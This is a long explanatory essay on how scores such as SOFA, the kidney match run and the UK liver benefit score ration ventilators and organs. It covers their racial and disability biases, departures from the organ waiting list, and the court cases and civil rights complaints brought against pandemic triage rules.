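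Time trials add more cut-offs, because staff rescore each patient several times. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, applied New York's rules and one other set to the records of 40,439 patients ventilated in 291 intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. Researchers in New York City later ran a similar simulation on 884 Covid-19 patients. Three hospitals had ventilated all of them between March and July 2020, so the researchers knew who survived with a ventilator.

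| Assessment | Blue, 2014–15 patients | Blue, Covid-19 patients | Blue Covid-19 patients who in fact survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.9% | 13.7% | 25.6% |
| 48 hours | 4.7% | 59.7% | 33.7% |
| 120 hours | 28.3% | 71.7% | 46.3% |
| 7 days | – | 87.5% | 69.4% |

The later a Covid-19 patient failed an assessment, the more likely they were to survive. By the seventh day, most patients in the blue band had total scores under 7 that were not improving, and nearly four in five of them survived. About 360 of the 884 patients left hospital alive. Under the simulated rules, only 65 of these survivors would have kept their ventilators long enough to do so.

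The rules would not necessarily have killed the rest, because the simulation took the ventilator from every blue patient, whether or not anyone else needed it. The protocol might have saved lives overall if the newcomers had done much better than the patients they replaced. But newcomers with Covid-19 would have been just as slow to recover, whereas half of the patients from 2014 and 2015 had needed a ventilator for two days or less. When the researchers moved the first reassessment from 48 to 120 hours, the number of simulated survivors rose by about half.

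### The same total, a different risk

In Miller and colleagues' records, Black and White patients had the same median SOFA total, 4, and similar shares of each group fell in each band. Comparisons of this kind had reassured people. An earlier test at two American hospitals had found no racial disparity in priority, and the New York City simulation found no significant difference by race in who would lose a ventilator. But equal shares are fair only if patients with the same total have the same risk of death, and here they did not. In New York's red band, 4.0% of Black patients and 5.1% of White patients died. Among patients in the same hospital, Black patients had 30% lower odds of death than White patients.

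Much of the difference seems to come from the kidney score. At the same kidney score, Black patients were less likely to die than White patients. At the same clotting score they were slightly more likely to die, and there was no clear difference for the other four organs. Hermsen and colleagues note that chronic kidney disease, which may account for 2 of Boyd's points, is more common among Black Americans. Kidney disease is probably not the whole explanation, because the difference between Black and White patients persisted after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

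Suppose two patients have the same chance of surviving, but one scores 6 and the other scores 8 because of 2 extra points for chronic kidney disease. The first is red and the second is yellow, and the second may get nothing. To estimate how often this might happen, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed for Black and White patients above the line to have the same adjusted death rate. In a shortage so severe that only the top band got care, the original cut-offs would have excluded 9.0% of Black patients whom the adjusted ones included under New York's system, and 15.6% under Pennsylvania's.

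Those percentages are probably less certain than they look, because the method matches the average risk of everyone above the line, not the risk of the people just below it. Black patients with totals from 6 to 8 died less often than White patients (10.9% against 12.4%), but those with totals from 9 to 11 died slightly more often (26.2% against 23.8%), a difference that could be due to chance. Raising New York's limit from 7 to 9 would therefore let in some patients for whom the records show no clear error. The data also come from before Covid-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* studied 2,320 people in the Yale New Haven system and found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a total of 6 or more, the point at which Pennsylvania's second band starts.

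### Proposed corrections

The most direct correction would be to set a different cut-off for Black patients. Hermsen and colleagues reject this, arguing that a score cannot openly rank one patient above another by race. They would rather repair the score.

One possible fix is to leave out the kidney points. *Admission creatinine and outcomes in very elderly critically ill patients* reports an AUC of 0.79 for SOFA both with and without creatinine, so removing it barely changed how well the score ranked patients. That result covers only very old patients, and it doesn't show whether leaving out the points also corrects the racial difference. The shorter score would also leave out real kidney failure in the patients who have it.

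Hermsen and colleagues propose adding age to the score. They add 0.26 to the SOFA total for each year over 18, so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 points of organ failure. Ames, at 58, would score 15.4 and Boyd, at 61, would score 21.2, so Ames would still go first. But if Cole is 40 and has a SOFA total of 7, Cole would score 12.7 and go ahead of Ames, whereas New York would hold a lottery between them.

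Adding age raised the AUC in the St. Louis hospitals from 0.54 to 0.62, which is still weak. It corrected the predictions for most age groups but only slightly reduced the overestimate for Black patients. Their predicted death rate fell from 13.6% to 13.4%, but 12.0% died.

The formula also gives strange results at the extremes. A 30-year-old with a SOFA total of 16 would score 19.1 and go ahead of an 80-year-old with a total of 4, who would score 20.1. Yet in Miller and colleagues' records, about two thirds of patients with totals of 15 or more died. Few of the patients Hermsen and colleagues used to build the formula had totals above 11, so it is probably unreliable above that level.

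There is also a legal objection to using age. In 2020 the federal health department's civil rights office warned against denying care because of judgments about a person's worth based on age or disability, and many states removed age from their plans or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues reply that the guidance was never binding, that the law allows more use of age than of race or disability, and that their score uses age only to estimate short-term survival. As with life-years, a more accurate estimate will not satisfy people who think everyone has an equal claim to care.

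Under a reserve system, the hospital sets aside some ventilators for a group, such as people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and uses the score only to choose among members of that group. Miller and colleagues mention this option because even a perfectly accurate score would not make up for some communities needing intensive care more often. A reserve doesn't make the score more accurate, though, and the people who set its size may have to accept fewer survivors overall in return for a fairer distribution.

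### The revised score

Ranzani and colleagues drew on the judgment of 60 specialists and data from 3.34 million intensive care admissions in nine countries to develop SOFA-2, the first revision of the score. They kept the six organs and the maximum of 24 but updated the treatments and cut-offs. Ames still scores 5. Boyd's low dose of norepinephrine now counts for 2 points instead of 3, so his total falls from 10 to 9 and he remains yellow. A patient on the same dose whose old total was 8 could fall to 7 and become red.

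Such changes would be common. In the American records that let Ranzani and colleagues score each patient with both versions, 49% kept the same total, 40% got a lower one and 11% a higher one. The limits of 7 and 11 in New York's protocol come from the old version, so if a hospital's software switched to the new one, some patients would move between bands without anyone deciding that they should.

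The revision predicts death barely better than the old version, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.77. Ranzani and colleagues say they were trying to describe organ failure better, not to compete with scores designed to predict death. The revision could make triage harsher for people on long-term dialysis, who now get all 4 kidney points whatever their creatinine. That is half of the 8 points at which New York's yellow band starts.

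Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested the new version on 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital. The score still performed worse for older patients, with an AUC of 0.85 for those under 45 and 0.72 for those 75 and over, and it predicted too few deaths among the oldest. The results for race were more encouraging. The score's ability to rank patients by risk did not differ significantly between racial groups, and its calibration differed only modestly. But the hospital had no record of race for 14.3% of the patients, who died at nearly twice the overall rate, so the racial bias may have shrunk or the missing records may be hiding it.

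Patients with the same total can have quite different risks of death. Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, matched Japanese patients who had identical SOFA-2 totals. Of those whose old SOFA total was at least 2 points higher than the new one, 9.0% died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% of those whose old total was at least 2 points lower. The pattern reversed when patients were matched on the old total, so each version reflects some risk that the other does not.

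### What a clinician can check

Scores from a trained model such as the Epic Deterioration Index are harder to trace than a SOFA total, which doctors can check against the table. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, built the index to warn staff that a patient on a ward may soon need intensive care. The software repeatedly combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing observations and age into a number from 0 to 100. Hospitals used it to monitor Covid-19 patients in 2020, when Epic had disclosed little about how it weighted these data or how well the index worked.

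A doctor could still notice that an input was wrong, such as a pulse typed in with an extra digit. But without the weights, the doctor could not work out how much the mistake had changed the score, or whether the model treated a long-standing kidney problem as a new one.

Outsiders can also test a points table more easily than a proprietary model. Miller and colleagues could calculate SOFA totals for old admissions because the formula is public, but researchers testing Epic's index needed a hospital that already ran it. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, tested it on 392 patients at the University of Michigan. The index predicted intensive care, ventilation or death with an AUC of 0.79. At a high cut-off, about three quarters of the patients it flagged deteriorated, but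 it missed 61% of all those who deteriorated.

But no doctor could have found the difference between Black and White patients by reading the SOFA table, which had been in print for 25 years when Miller and colleagues published their results. Finding it took thousands of patients' outcomes, and finding such a difference in a trained model does too.

Hospitals kept using Epic's index after the pandemic. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals. The index had an AUC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score, a points table that a nurse can add up on paper. eCART, another trained model, had the highest AUC, about 0.90, but Edelson had helped develop it. From January 2025 a federal rule required makers of certified record systems to tell users how they had developed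 and tested the predictive models they supplied. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

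## Organ allocation, where a computer ranking binds

American hospitals hardly used the ventilator protocols they wrote for an emergency, but transplant teams use a computer's ranking of patients every day. Organs are always scarce, so they are rationed even when no crisis has been declared. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surgeons performed 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024. More than 100,000 people were still waiting for an organ in May 2025, and an average of 13 die each day before receiving one.

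The match run is the ranked list of patients for one donated organ. Its rules come from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a partnership between government and the transplant community that Congress set up in 1984. A contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), runs the software, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees the system. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* explains that staff must offer an organ to patients in the order they are ranked, so on paper the ranking is binding.

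### From registration to offer

Long before there is a donor, a transplant hospital registers each candidate and enters facts such as blood group, antibodies and the date dialysis began. It also enters limits on the organs it would consider for that person, such as none from a donor over 70. When someone becomes a donor, staff at the local organ procurement organization (OPO), a nonprofit that recovers organs in its region, enter the donor's blood group, age, medical history and test results.

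The software removes every candidate who could not use the organ or whose hospital has ruled out such a donor. It sorts the rest into classes, some of which come ahead of others regardless of points, and then orders the people within each class by points. For kidneys, the classes depend on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which estimates how long a kidney will last from facts about the donor such as age, diabetes and creatinine. A kidney with a lower percentage is expected to last longer. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) lists four bands, 0–20%, 21–34%, 35–85% and 86–100%, each with its own order of priority.

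OPO staff then contact the hospital of the first person on the list. A surgeon or physician there accepts or declines on the patient's behalf, and a patient who hears of the offer can also refuse it. If either refuses, the offer moves to the next person.

This example uses the points table in national kidney policy to compare two invented candidates, Dunn and Ellis, who are in the same class for a particular kidney.

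| | Dunn | Points | Ellis | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, 1 point a year | 6 years | 6.00 | 4 years | 4.00 |
| Share of donors whose kidneys the patient's antibodies would attack | 0% | 0 | 85% | 4.05 |
| Tissue match (HLA-DR), 1 point for one mismatch, 2 for none | one mismatch | 1.00 | two mismatches | 0 |
| Distance from donor hospital, from 2 points at zero down to none at 250 nautical miles | 50 miles | 1.60 | 200 miles | 0.40 |
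| **Total** | | **8.60** | | **8.45** |

Dunn gets the first offer. If Ellis had started dialysis two months earlier, Ellis would have got it.

Most of these points set how much one patient's claim counts against another's. Unlike SOFA totals, they don't measure how sick anyone is or predict who will survive. Antibodies against 85% of donors earn as many points as about four years of waiting, because so few kidneys will suit Ellis. The points rise steeply above 85%, to more than 200 for a patient whose antibodies would attack practically every donor's kidney. Clinical data can show how rarely Ellis will get a compatible offer, but somebody had to decide how many years of Dunn's waiting that should outweigh.

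### Declining an offer

If a surgeon declines a kidney for Dunn, it goes to Ellis, because the formula ranked Ellis second, and Dunn keeps her place on the list for the next one. The surgeon has judged that the kidney is wrong for Dunn, perhaps because it comes from an older donor or because she has an infection this week, and has not compared her with Ellis.

Refusals still have a large effect on who gets a transplant. A researcher quoted in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (Neergaard, 2026) reported a 16-fold variation between hospitals in how quickly a patient gets a kidney. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older, sicker donors. The Arizona woman, Katherine Screws, lost her small intestine in a car crash, and her hospital predicted a transplant within about six months. She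 was still waiting well over two years later, when an organ procurement organization showed her how hospitals differ in the organs they refuse. She moved to a hospital across the country and had her transplant within weeks.

Most patients never learn of the offers that their hospitals turn down. Telling patients "when transplant programs decline organs on their behalf" was among the changes that government-commissioned studies examined, according to JD Supra's *GAO Recommends Reforms to Organ Transplantation Oversight*. HRSA had the results by December 2025 but had not decided how to act on them. Patients who don't know about declined offers can't tell whether they are still waiting because they rank low or because their surgeon is cautious, and only the surgeon's caution is a reason to change hospitals.

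### Leaving the list

In allocation out of sequence, OPO staff stop working down the match run and offer the organ to a hospital they think likely to use it. That hospital can give it to any of its patients, whatever their rank. The patients they skip have not declined the organ, and neither have their surgeons, who may not know it was available. OPO staff record a code for each person they pass over, such as "offer not made due to expedited placement attempt".

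This used to be rare. He and colleagues put it at about 1 in 45 transplanted organs in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 by 2024. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) report 4,595 such kidney transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. OPO staff also departed from the list order much sooner. The first out-of-sequence code typically appeared at about the 466th place in 2020 and at the 29th in 2024.

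OPOs argue that they do this to save organs. A kidney deteriorates on ice, and a hundred refusals can take so long that nobody will accept it. AOPO, the association that represents them, calls out-of-sequence offers a rescue pathway and blames policies that make it hard for hospitals to accept organs. OPTN replies that the share of donated organs that go unused has risen along with out-of-sequence allocation. This is weaker evidence than it looks because OPOs have also been recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which would push up both figures.

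Yu and colleagues ran a better test, using 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated in list order and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from one donor are nearly the same quality, so the comparison mostly rules out poor organ quality as the reason for departing from the list.

| | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney that left it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list (median) | 9 | 462 |
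| Years on dialysis, among those who had needed it (median) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Survival after the transplant did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, nearly 58% of the kidneys allocated outside the list order were right kidneys, whose shorter vein makes the surgery harder, and they had spent about five hours longer on ice. These differences might explain some of the haste in placing them, but not why the recipients were so much more likely to have waited less and to have better insurance. The most likely reason is that hospitals with such patients are the ones that accept unusual offers, but the study could not establish OPO staff's reasons.

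### The official response

In February 2025 the health secretary ordered the network to stop the practice from spreading. OPTN (2025) replied with a plan to rewrite its definitions and bring members back into compliance, which HRSA thought too slow. In a letter that May, HRSA (2025) told the network to warn the organizations that left the list most often. The letter also repeated a ruling that OPOs cannot use the one exception in the regulations to skip people in advance. That exception allows a hospital that has received an organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it to transplant it into someone else, so that it doesn't go to waste.

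In August 2025, the federal health department opened a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocations by organization (HHS 2025). It showed that 15.2% of allocations were out of sequence in June (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*), compared with 19% for 2024 as a whole. A study by He and colleagues found a similar fall for kidneys, from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the year after. Among the worst kidneys, those in the 86–100% band, the rate stayed around 30%. At least for this band, that fits the OPOs' account that some kidneys are hard to place however strictly the list is enforced.

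The network has since tried to accommodate them. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes three draft proposals from a working group: a definition of an offer, a faster official route for hard-to-place kidneys, and closer checks on members. Some of this work was on hold as of the network's April board meeting, partly because it depends on new software (minutes, OPTN, 2026). The faster route would replace overrides with a rule under which staff could move a kidney quickly only if it met criteria that a committee had published beforehand.

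HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) announced a planned regulation that would, for the first time, let the health secretary directly enforce certain critical OPTN policies. If those include the allocation rules, the match run has been less binding than it looked, because the secretary could not enforce its rules directly. The rules were written as commands, but for several years the staff who ran the match departed from them thousands of times a year, and usually the only consequence was a code recorded in a database.

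Some cases fall between declining an organ and reordering the list. A December letter from HRSA (2025) addressed a practice called an open offer, in which a hospital accepts an organ for a patient near the top of the list, then decides to give it to a "backup" candidate. The OPO changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in the system, so the record shows an ordinary refusal even though the hospital chose between two people. If the first patient had become too ill for surgery, the switch would be harmless and might even save the organ. If the hospital simply preferred the second patient, it has reordered the list. The database entry would be the same either way, so an accurate count of departures from the list requires the reason for each refusal.

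### When the formula does the harm

Overseers can detect a skipped patient by comparing what staff did with the match run's ranking. This comparison cannot reveal an error in the formula itself, because the records of staff who followed the ranking would match it even if the formula were wrong.

In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, began to offer many donated livers to whichever adult had the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how many of the next five years a patient would live with the donated liver and subtracts how many they would live without it. Suppose a 30-year-old is expected to live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a gain of 1.1 years. A 62-year-old who is expected to live 2 years without a transplant and 4 with one would gain 2 years, and so is offered the liver first. The score counts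 only the first five years, although the 30-year-old might have lived another 35 years with the liver.

The prediction also includes age directly, which raises older patients' scores because they are more likely to die while they wait. Researchers in Edinburgh modelled the score in 2024 and found that it ranked older patients above younger ones whose livers were failing just as badly. Some younger patients could hardly score high enough to be offered a liver, however ill they became. Including age lowered younger patients' priority for a liver, whereas adding it to SOFA would raise their priority for a ventilator.

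Both results follow correctly from the scheme's aim of preventing deaths within five years, which favours people who are likely to die in that time. Few people would choose that aim if they saw how it affected a 30-year-old, but the five-year limit looks like a technical detail. A longer limit would also have a drawback, because 20-year predictions rely on data from patients treated decades ago. NHS Blood and Transplant was still using the score in late 2024, with a committee of liver specialists advising on it.

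The American case began with the equations that laboratories use to estimate kidney function from creatinine. The equations in common use multiplied the result for Black patients by about 1.16 or 1.21. A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to collect waiting time for a transplant when estimated function falls to 20 or below. If Ellis is Black and his estimate would be 18 without the multiplier, multiplying by 1.16 raises it to 20.9, and he does not start to collect waiting time.

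In 2021 the main American kidney societies recommended an equation without race. The OPTN barred the race-based versions in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black candidates who had lost waiting time and submit corrections. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received corrections by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. A correction of that length would give Ellis 1.7 more points, for a total of 10.15, and move Ellis ahead of Dunn. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then slowly declined. Transplants among other candidates did not change significantly, which is some reassurance to patients in Dunn's position, though in any single match run a correction for one person moves another down.

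Corrections could not help people who had died waiting or become too ill for surgery. Anthony Randall, a Black kidney patient in Los Angeles, sued UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital in April 2023, in a proposed class action over waiting time lost to the old equation. The software had ranked him as its rules required, and his complaint was about the inputs to the match run and the people responsible for them.

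The index that grades donated kidneys also included race, which made kidneys from Black donors look shorter-lived. The OPTN removed race from the index in October 2024, together with hepatitis C. The change improved the median score of kidneys from Black donors from 69% to 58%, according to HRSA's *Six-Month Monitoring Shows Expected Progress After KDPI Policy Change*. He and colleagues found that the share of these kidneys that surgeons used rose from 66.9% to 71.5%. Within most score bands, however, the share fell, and He and colleagues suggest that surgeons may still be marking down kidneys from Black donors out of habit. The fall could also come from the regrouping. When the best kidneys in a band move up to a better one and others move in from below, the original band may get worse even if surgeons' judgments haven't changed.

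### Language models and kidneys

No transplant system uses a language model to rank patients, but researchers have tested how one might do so. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, first circulated in 2025, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to allocate one kidney between two invented patients. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those people had given to the same questions in earlier surveys.

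The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better on every trait, but differed over which traits mattered more. In one experiment, 289 people ranked eight kinds of patient and tended to put youth ahead of light drinking. Many of the models did the opposite. DeepSeek's models chose the younger patient every time, even when that meant choosing a heavy drinker with a history of cancer over a healthy older person who rarely drank. Some models gave no weight to dependants, or preferred the patient with fewer.

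The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the answers from the models, each of which answered the whole set 60 times. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Further training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%, while a decision tree, a simple flowchart fitted to the same data, reached 78%. Even after the training, in more than three quarters of the cases where a person had chosen the coin, the models did not.

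In September 2026 the press reported the study as a disagreement between machines and doctors. Montor (2026), in *Greffe de rein, l’IA ne tranche pas comme les médecins*, wrote that the researchers had compared the models with health professionals, and Euronews, in *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026), contrasted chatbots with "human doctors". The study compared the models with survey respondents, mostly from Western and well-educated populations, so it can't show that AI disagrees with transplant doctors, who in any case do not make this choice. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

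The match run is rightly uniform, since Dunn's place shouldn't depend on who was working that night. The source of a uniform answer matters more than its uniformity. The kidney formula doesn't count drinking or dependants, and anyone can look up the 4.05 points that Ellis received and object to them. A language model that preferred light drinkers would be applying a weight that no committee had chosen and that might change with the next version, without the public comment that a change to OPTN policy requires. People who choose a coin flip also help an allocator by showing that the facts don't separate these two patients. New York's ventilator rules provide a lottery for such cases.

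### Who chose Dunn

Dunn ranked ahead of Ellis because of how the formula weighs years of waiting, antibodies, tissue match and distance against one another. The OPTN's kidney committee worked out those weights, but others limit its choices. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) records that the board had told the committee which goals a replacement formula should serve, including wasting fewer kidneys and reducing out-of-sequence allocation. OPTN's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) lists weights that modellers had optimized to meet such goals. HRSA then paused the project until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation.

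A score of this newer kind is already in force for lungs. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the OPTN asking them to explain recent policy actions on the score and the allocation process around it.

The software adds little judgment. It applies the ratio to whoever is on the list that night, and a competent clerk with the same table and enough time would produce the same order. A coding error could put Ellis first without anyone intending it, but that would be a failure to carry out the decision.

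The transplant cannot happen unless a surgeon accepts the kidney for Dunn, but the surgeon decides only whether this kidney is good enough for Dunn. The surgeon doesn't need to know that Ellis exists, and couldn't choose Ellis even if he seemed the better candidate. Although a doctor signs for every transplant, the committee chose between the patients, whom it would never meet, when it fixed the points. This matters to anyone drafting a ban on life-or-death decisions by machines.

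OPO staff who depart from the match-run list come closest to choosing between particular patients at the time of allocation, a discretion no one else has under the match run. In the pairs Yu and colleagues studied, the kidneys these staff diverted went disproportionately to people who had waited less.

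## Lawsuits and complaints against pandemic triage rules

Anthony Randall sued over waiting time he had already lost. People who objected to pandemic triage rules had to act before the rules harmed them, because a patient who loses a ventilator under such a rule will probably die before they can complain. In New York, ventilator users went to court over guidelines that no hospital had yet applied. In Germany, disabled people persuaded the constitutional court that the country needed a triage law. Four years later, the same court struck that law down after a group of doctors challenged it.

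### The New York suit

Michelle Brose, a biology student at Columbia University, had used a ventilator since 1994 and could not breathe without one. In 2020, classmates joking online about ventilator shortages shared a link that led her to New York's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*. She concluded that she could not go to hospital if she caught Covid-19, because staff might take her own ventilator and give it to someone else. That October she, three other ventilator users and three organizations, including the disability rights group Not Dead Yet, sued New York's governor and health commissioner under federal disability law (Not Dead Yet, *Class Action Complaint*, 2020).

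Brose had read the guidelines correctly. They exempted ventilators in people's homes, but applied the protocol to ventilator users who went to hospital, as to anyone else. The Task Force admitted that this could put such people in the "difficult position of choosing between life-sustaining ventilation and urgent medical care". It reasoned that letting them keep their machines might appear to favour them over the general public. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the National Disability Rights Network (2022) replied that members of the general public do not risk losing the machine that keeps them alive when they go to hospital. It also argued that a personal ventilator may be of little use to another patient. If so, taking it could kill its owner without saving anyone else.

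In NCLEJ's *Lawsuit Challenges the New York State Department of Health's Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*, the plaintiffs' lawyers described the method as a "mechanical scoring system". They also stressed in the complaint that a triage officer who never met the patient would make the decision. This mattered to people who needed someone to speak for them. Peri Finkelstein, who was 20, could not easily talk at night because of her ventilator setup, and her parents had always stayed with her in hospital. Hospitals had already replaced Mike Volkman's own ventilator with one of theirs against his wishes.

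But the remedy the plaintiffs requested was much narrower than their criticism. They wanted the state to amend the guidelines so that hospitals could not reallocate personal ventilators, especially when no replacement was ready. If they had won, hospitals would still have used SOFA to rank everybody else, and the triage officer would still have worked from the chart.

The plaintiffs also got the direction of the SOFA score wrong. Failing lungs raise the total, and New York gives priority to patients with low totals, but the plaintiffs alleged that disability gives ventilator users "reduced" totals and that hospitals would give their ventilators to people with higher ones. They were right that the score could work against them, but the time trials were the greater danger.

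The network's brief borrowed the example of a 32-year-old man with cystic fibrosis who brings his own ventilator to hospital and needs treatment for appendicitis. If his lungs get the worst score, 4, and his other organs are normal, his total of 4 puts him in the red band and he keeps the ventilator. His lungs will not recover, so his total is still 4 after 48 hours, and an unchanged total moves him to yellow. If it is still 4 after 120 hours, he moves to blue, and the officer can give his ventilator to the next eligible patient, even though staff could have cured his appendicitis by then. The New York Civil Liberties Union made a broader version of this point to federal officials, warning that the guidelines would disqualify many disabled people whose conditions slow their recovery.

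### Why the courts would not decide it

Federal courts in the United States hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. This requires a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant probably caused, and that a court could remedy. In 2021 the trial judge, Brown, dismissed *Not Dead Yet v. Cuomo*, calling it a "creative, if peculiar" case about voluntary guidelines.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed on 23 November 2022 in *Not Dead Yet v. Hochul*, noting that the guidelines were by their own terms "voluntary and non-binding". The judges said they were sensitive to the concern that emergency plans should not discriminate against people who depend on ventilators. But they found only a possible future injury, and the law required one that was "certainly impending". They did not rule on whether the guidelines were discriminatory.

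The plaintiffs had expected this argument. They pointed out in their complaint that hospitals had told the Task Force they would rather have state guidance than write their own, and that the Task Force "strongly recommends" that every provider follow the guidelines. Northwell Health, the state's largest provider, with 23 hospitals, had said publicly that it would use them if it ran out of ventilators. The plaintiffs also argued that the guidelines were already doing harm. Finkelstein did not leave her house for months after she heard about them, and others said they would not seek hospital care.

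The appeal court answered that last argument by citing *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision about government surveillance, which held that people cannot create an injury by taking precautions against a harm that is not certainly impending. There is a reasonable case for applying that here, because nobody would lose a ventilator unless there was a severe shortage, a hospital adopted the guidelines, and a ventilator user was admitted there during the shortage. New York got through the worst weeks of 2020 without all of these happening together. A court that ruled on every untested emergency plan would also spend much of its time on plans that nobody ever used.

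The appeal court told plaintiffs to wait until they had firm grounds for thinking that somebody might put such a plan into use, but little time would be left by then. When Idaho activated its crisis plan in September 2021, it told the public the next morning, so a patient admitted overnight could have come under crisis rules without knowing it. A hospital's appeal process would not help much either, since New York's guidelines allow a family to object immediately only to a procedural or technical error. The network warned that a judge would have to decide the case in a hurry and in the middle of a catastrophe. The hospital would presumably also tell the judge that another patient would die if the court intervened.

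Ventilator users still have some legal options. A surge usually builds over days or weeks, so lawyers who had prepared their filings could ask for an emergency order as soon as a state seemed likely to act. The 2022 decision is also a summary order, which does not bind later courts as precedent. But because the guidelines are voluntary, it is hard to find anyone to sue. The state can argue that hospitals decide whether to follow them, and a hospital that has not yet run short of ventilators can argue that it has not made any decision.

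### Complaints to the federal civil rights office

One of the plaintiffs, Disability Rights New York, had already complained to the civil rights office of the federal health department in April 2020. Complainants there do not have to prove standing as they would in court, so the office can examine a plan that nobody has used. Several other states changed their rules, but in New York's case the talks failed, and the complaint was still pending when the lawsuit began.

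The Alabama complaint was resolved the fastest. The state's 2010 plan had described people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia as poor candidates for a ventilator. Disability groups complained in March 2020, and the office closed the matter on 8 April after the state took the old plan off its websites and confirmed that it would not use it. The criterion they objected to singled out a diagnosis and involved no score, so the state could simply delete it.

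Tennessee's revision, which the office announced on 26 June 2020, went further. The state removed its list of excluded conditions and stopped using long-term life expectancy to set priority. It told hospitals not to take a ventilator a patient had brought from home, the protection Brose and the others wanted from New York. Utah made similar changes that August. Tennessee also accepted that staff might need to adjust the organ failure score for a patient with a disability.

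The legal term for this is a reasonable modification, and the Glasgow Coma Scale shows why a score might need one. The scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully awake patient who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy gets 4, 1 and 6, a total of 11 instead of 15. This adds 2 points to his SOFA total, even though his brain is working as it always has. Under a reasonable modification, staff would compare him with his usual condition and leave out those 2 points.

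Boyd might have a similar claim, since chronic kidney disease can count as a disability. If a creatinine of 2.6 is normal for him and staff ignored the 2 points it adds, his total would fall from 10 to 8. He would still be yellow, but the same adjustment would move a patient with a total of 9 to red. The modification brings individual judgment back into the process, because somebody who knows the patient has to say what is normal for him. That judgment affects only the measurement, and the total still sets his band. It also would not correct the racial miscalibration of SOFA, which shows up only in the records of thousands of patients.

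The office had negotiated these revisions, and no court had ruled on them. Each covered a single state, and at least one came late. Arizona had activated crisis standards in 2020, but the office did not announce its help in revising that state's plan until 25 May 2021. In January 2022 the National Disability Rights Network complained that New York, which other states regarded as a leader on triage, was still refusing to change.

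In May 2024 the health department wrote some of these principles into regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including nearly every hospital. The rule bars hospitals from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the person will be a burden, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. A professional may still decline a treatment if, based on current medical knowledge or the best available evidence, it is not clinically appropriate for the particular patient.

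The rule took effect in July 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn it that September, objecting mainly to what it said about gender dysphoria and about care in the community. In December 2025 the department proposed an amendment on gender dysphoria. Neither the suit nor the proposal was mainly about medical treatment, and the part of the rule that covers it was still in force at the start of 2026. The rule gives patients stronger grounds than the 2020 agreements did, but a patient would still have to show standing to enforce it in federal court before a shortage.

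### England's frailty score

A dispute in England lasted only five days. On 20 March 2020 NICE, which publishes clinical guidance for the health service, told hospitals to assess every adult on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), based largely on how much help a person needs with everyday life. Doctors were to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or above.

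The scale's designers had developed it for older people, for whom a growing need for help is often a sign of failing health. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability can score 5 for needing help with money and travel, and somebody who has always relied on others for washing and dressing can score 7. Neither score is much use for predicting whether the person would survive pneumonia.

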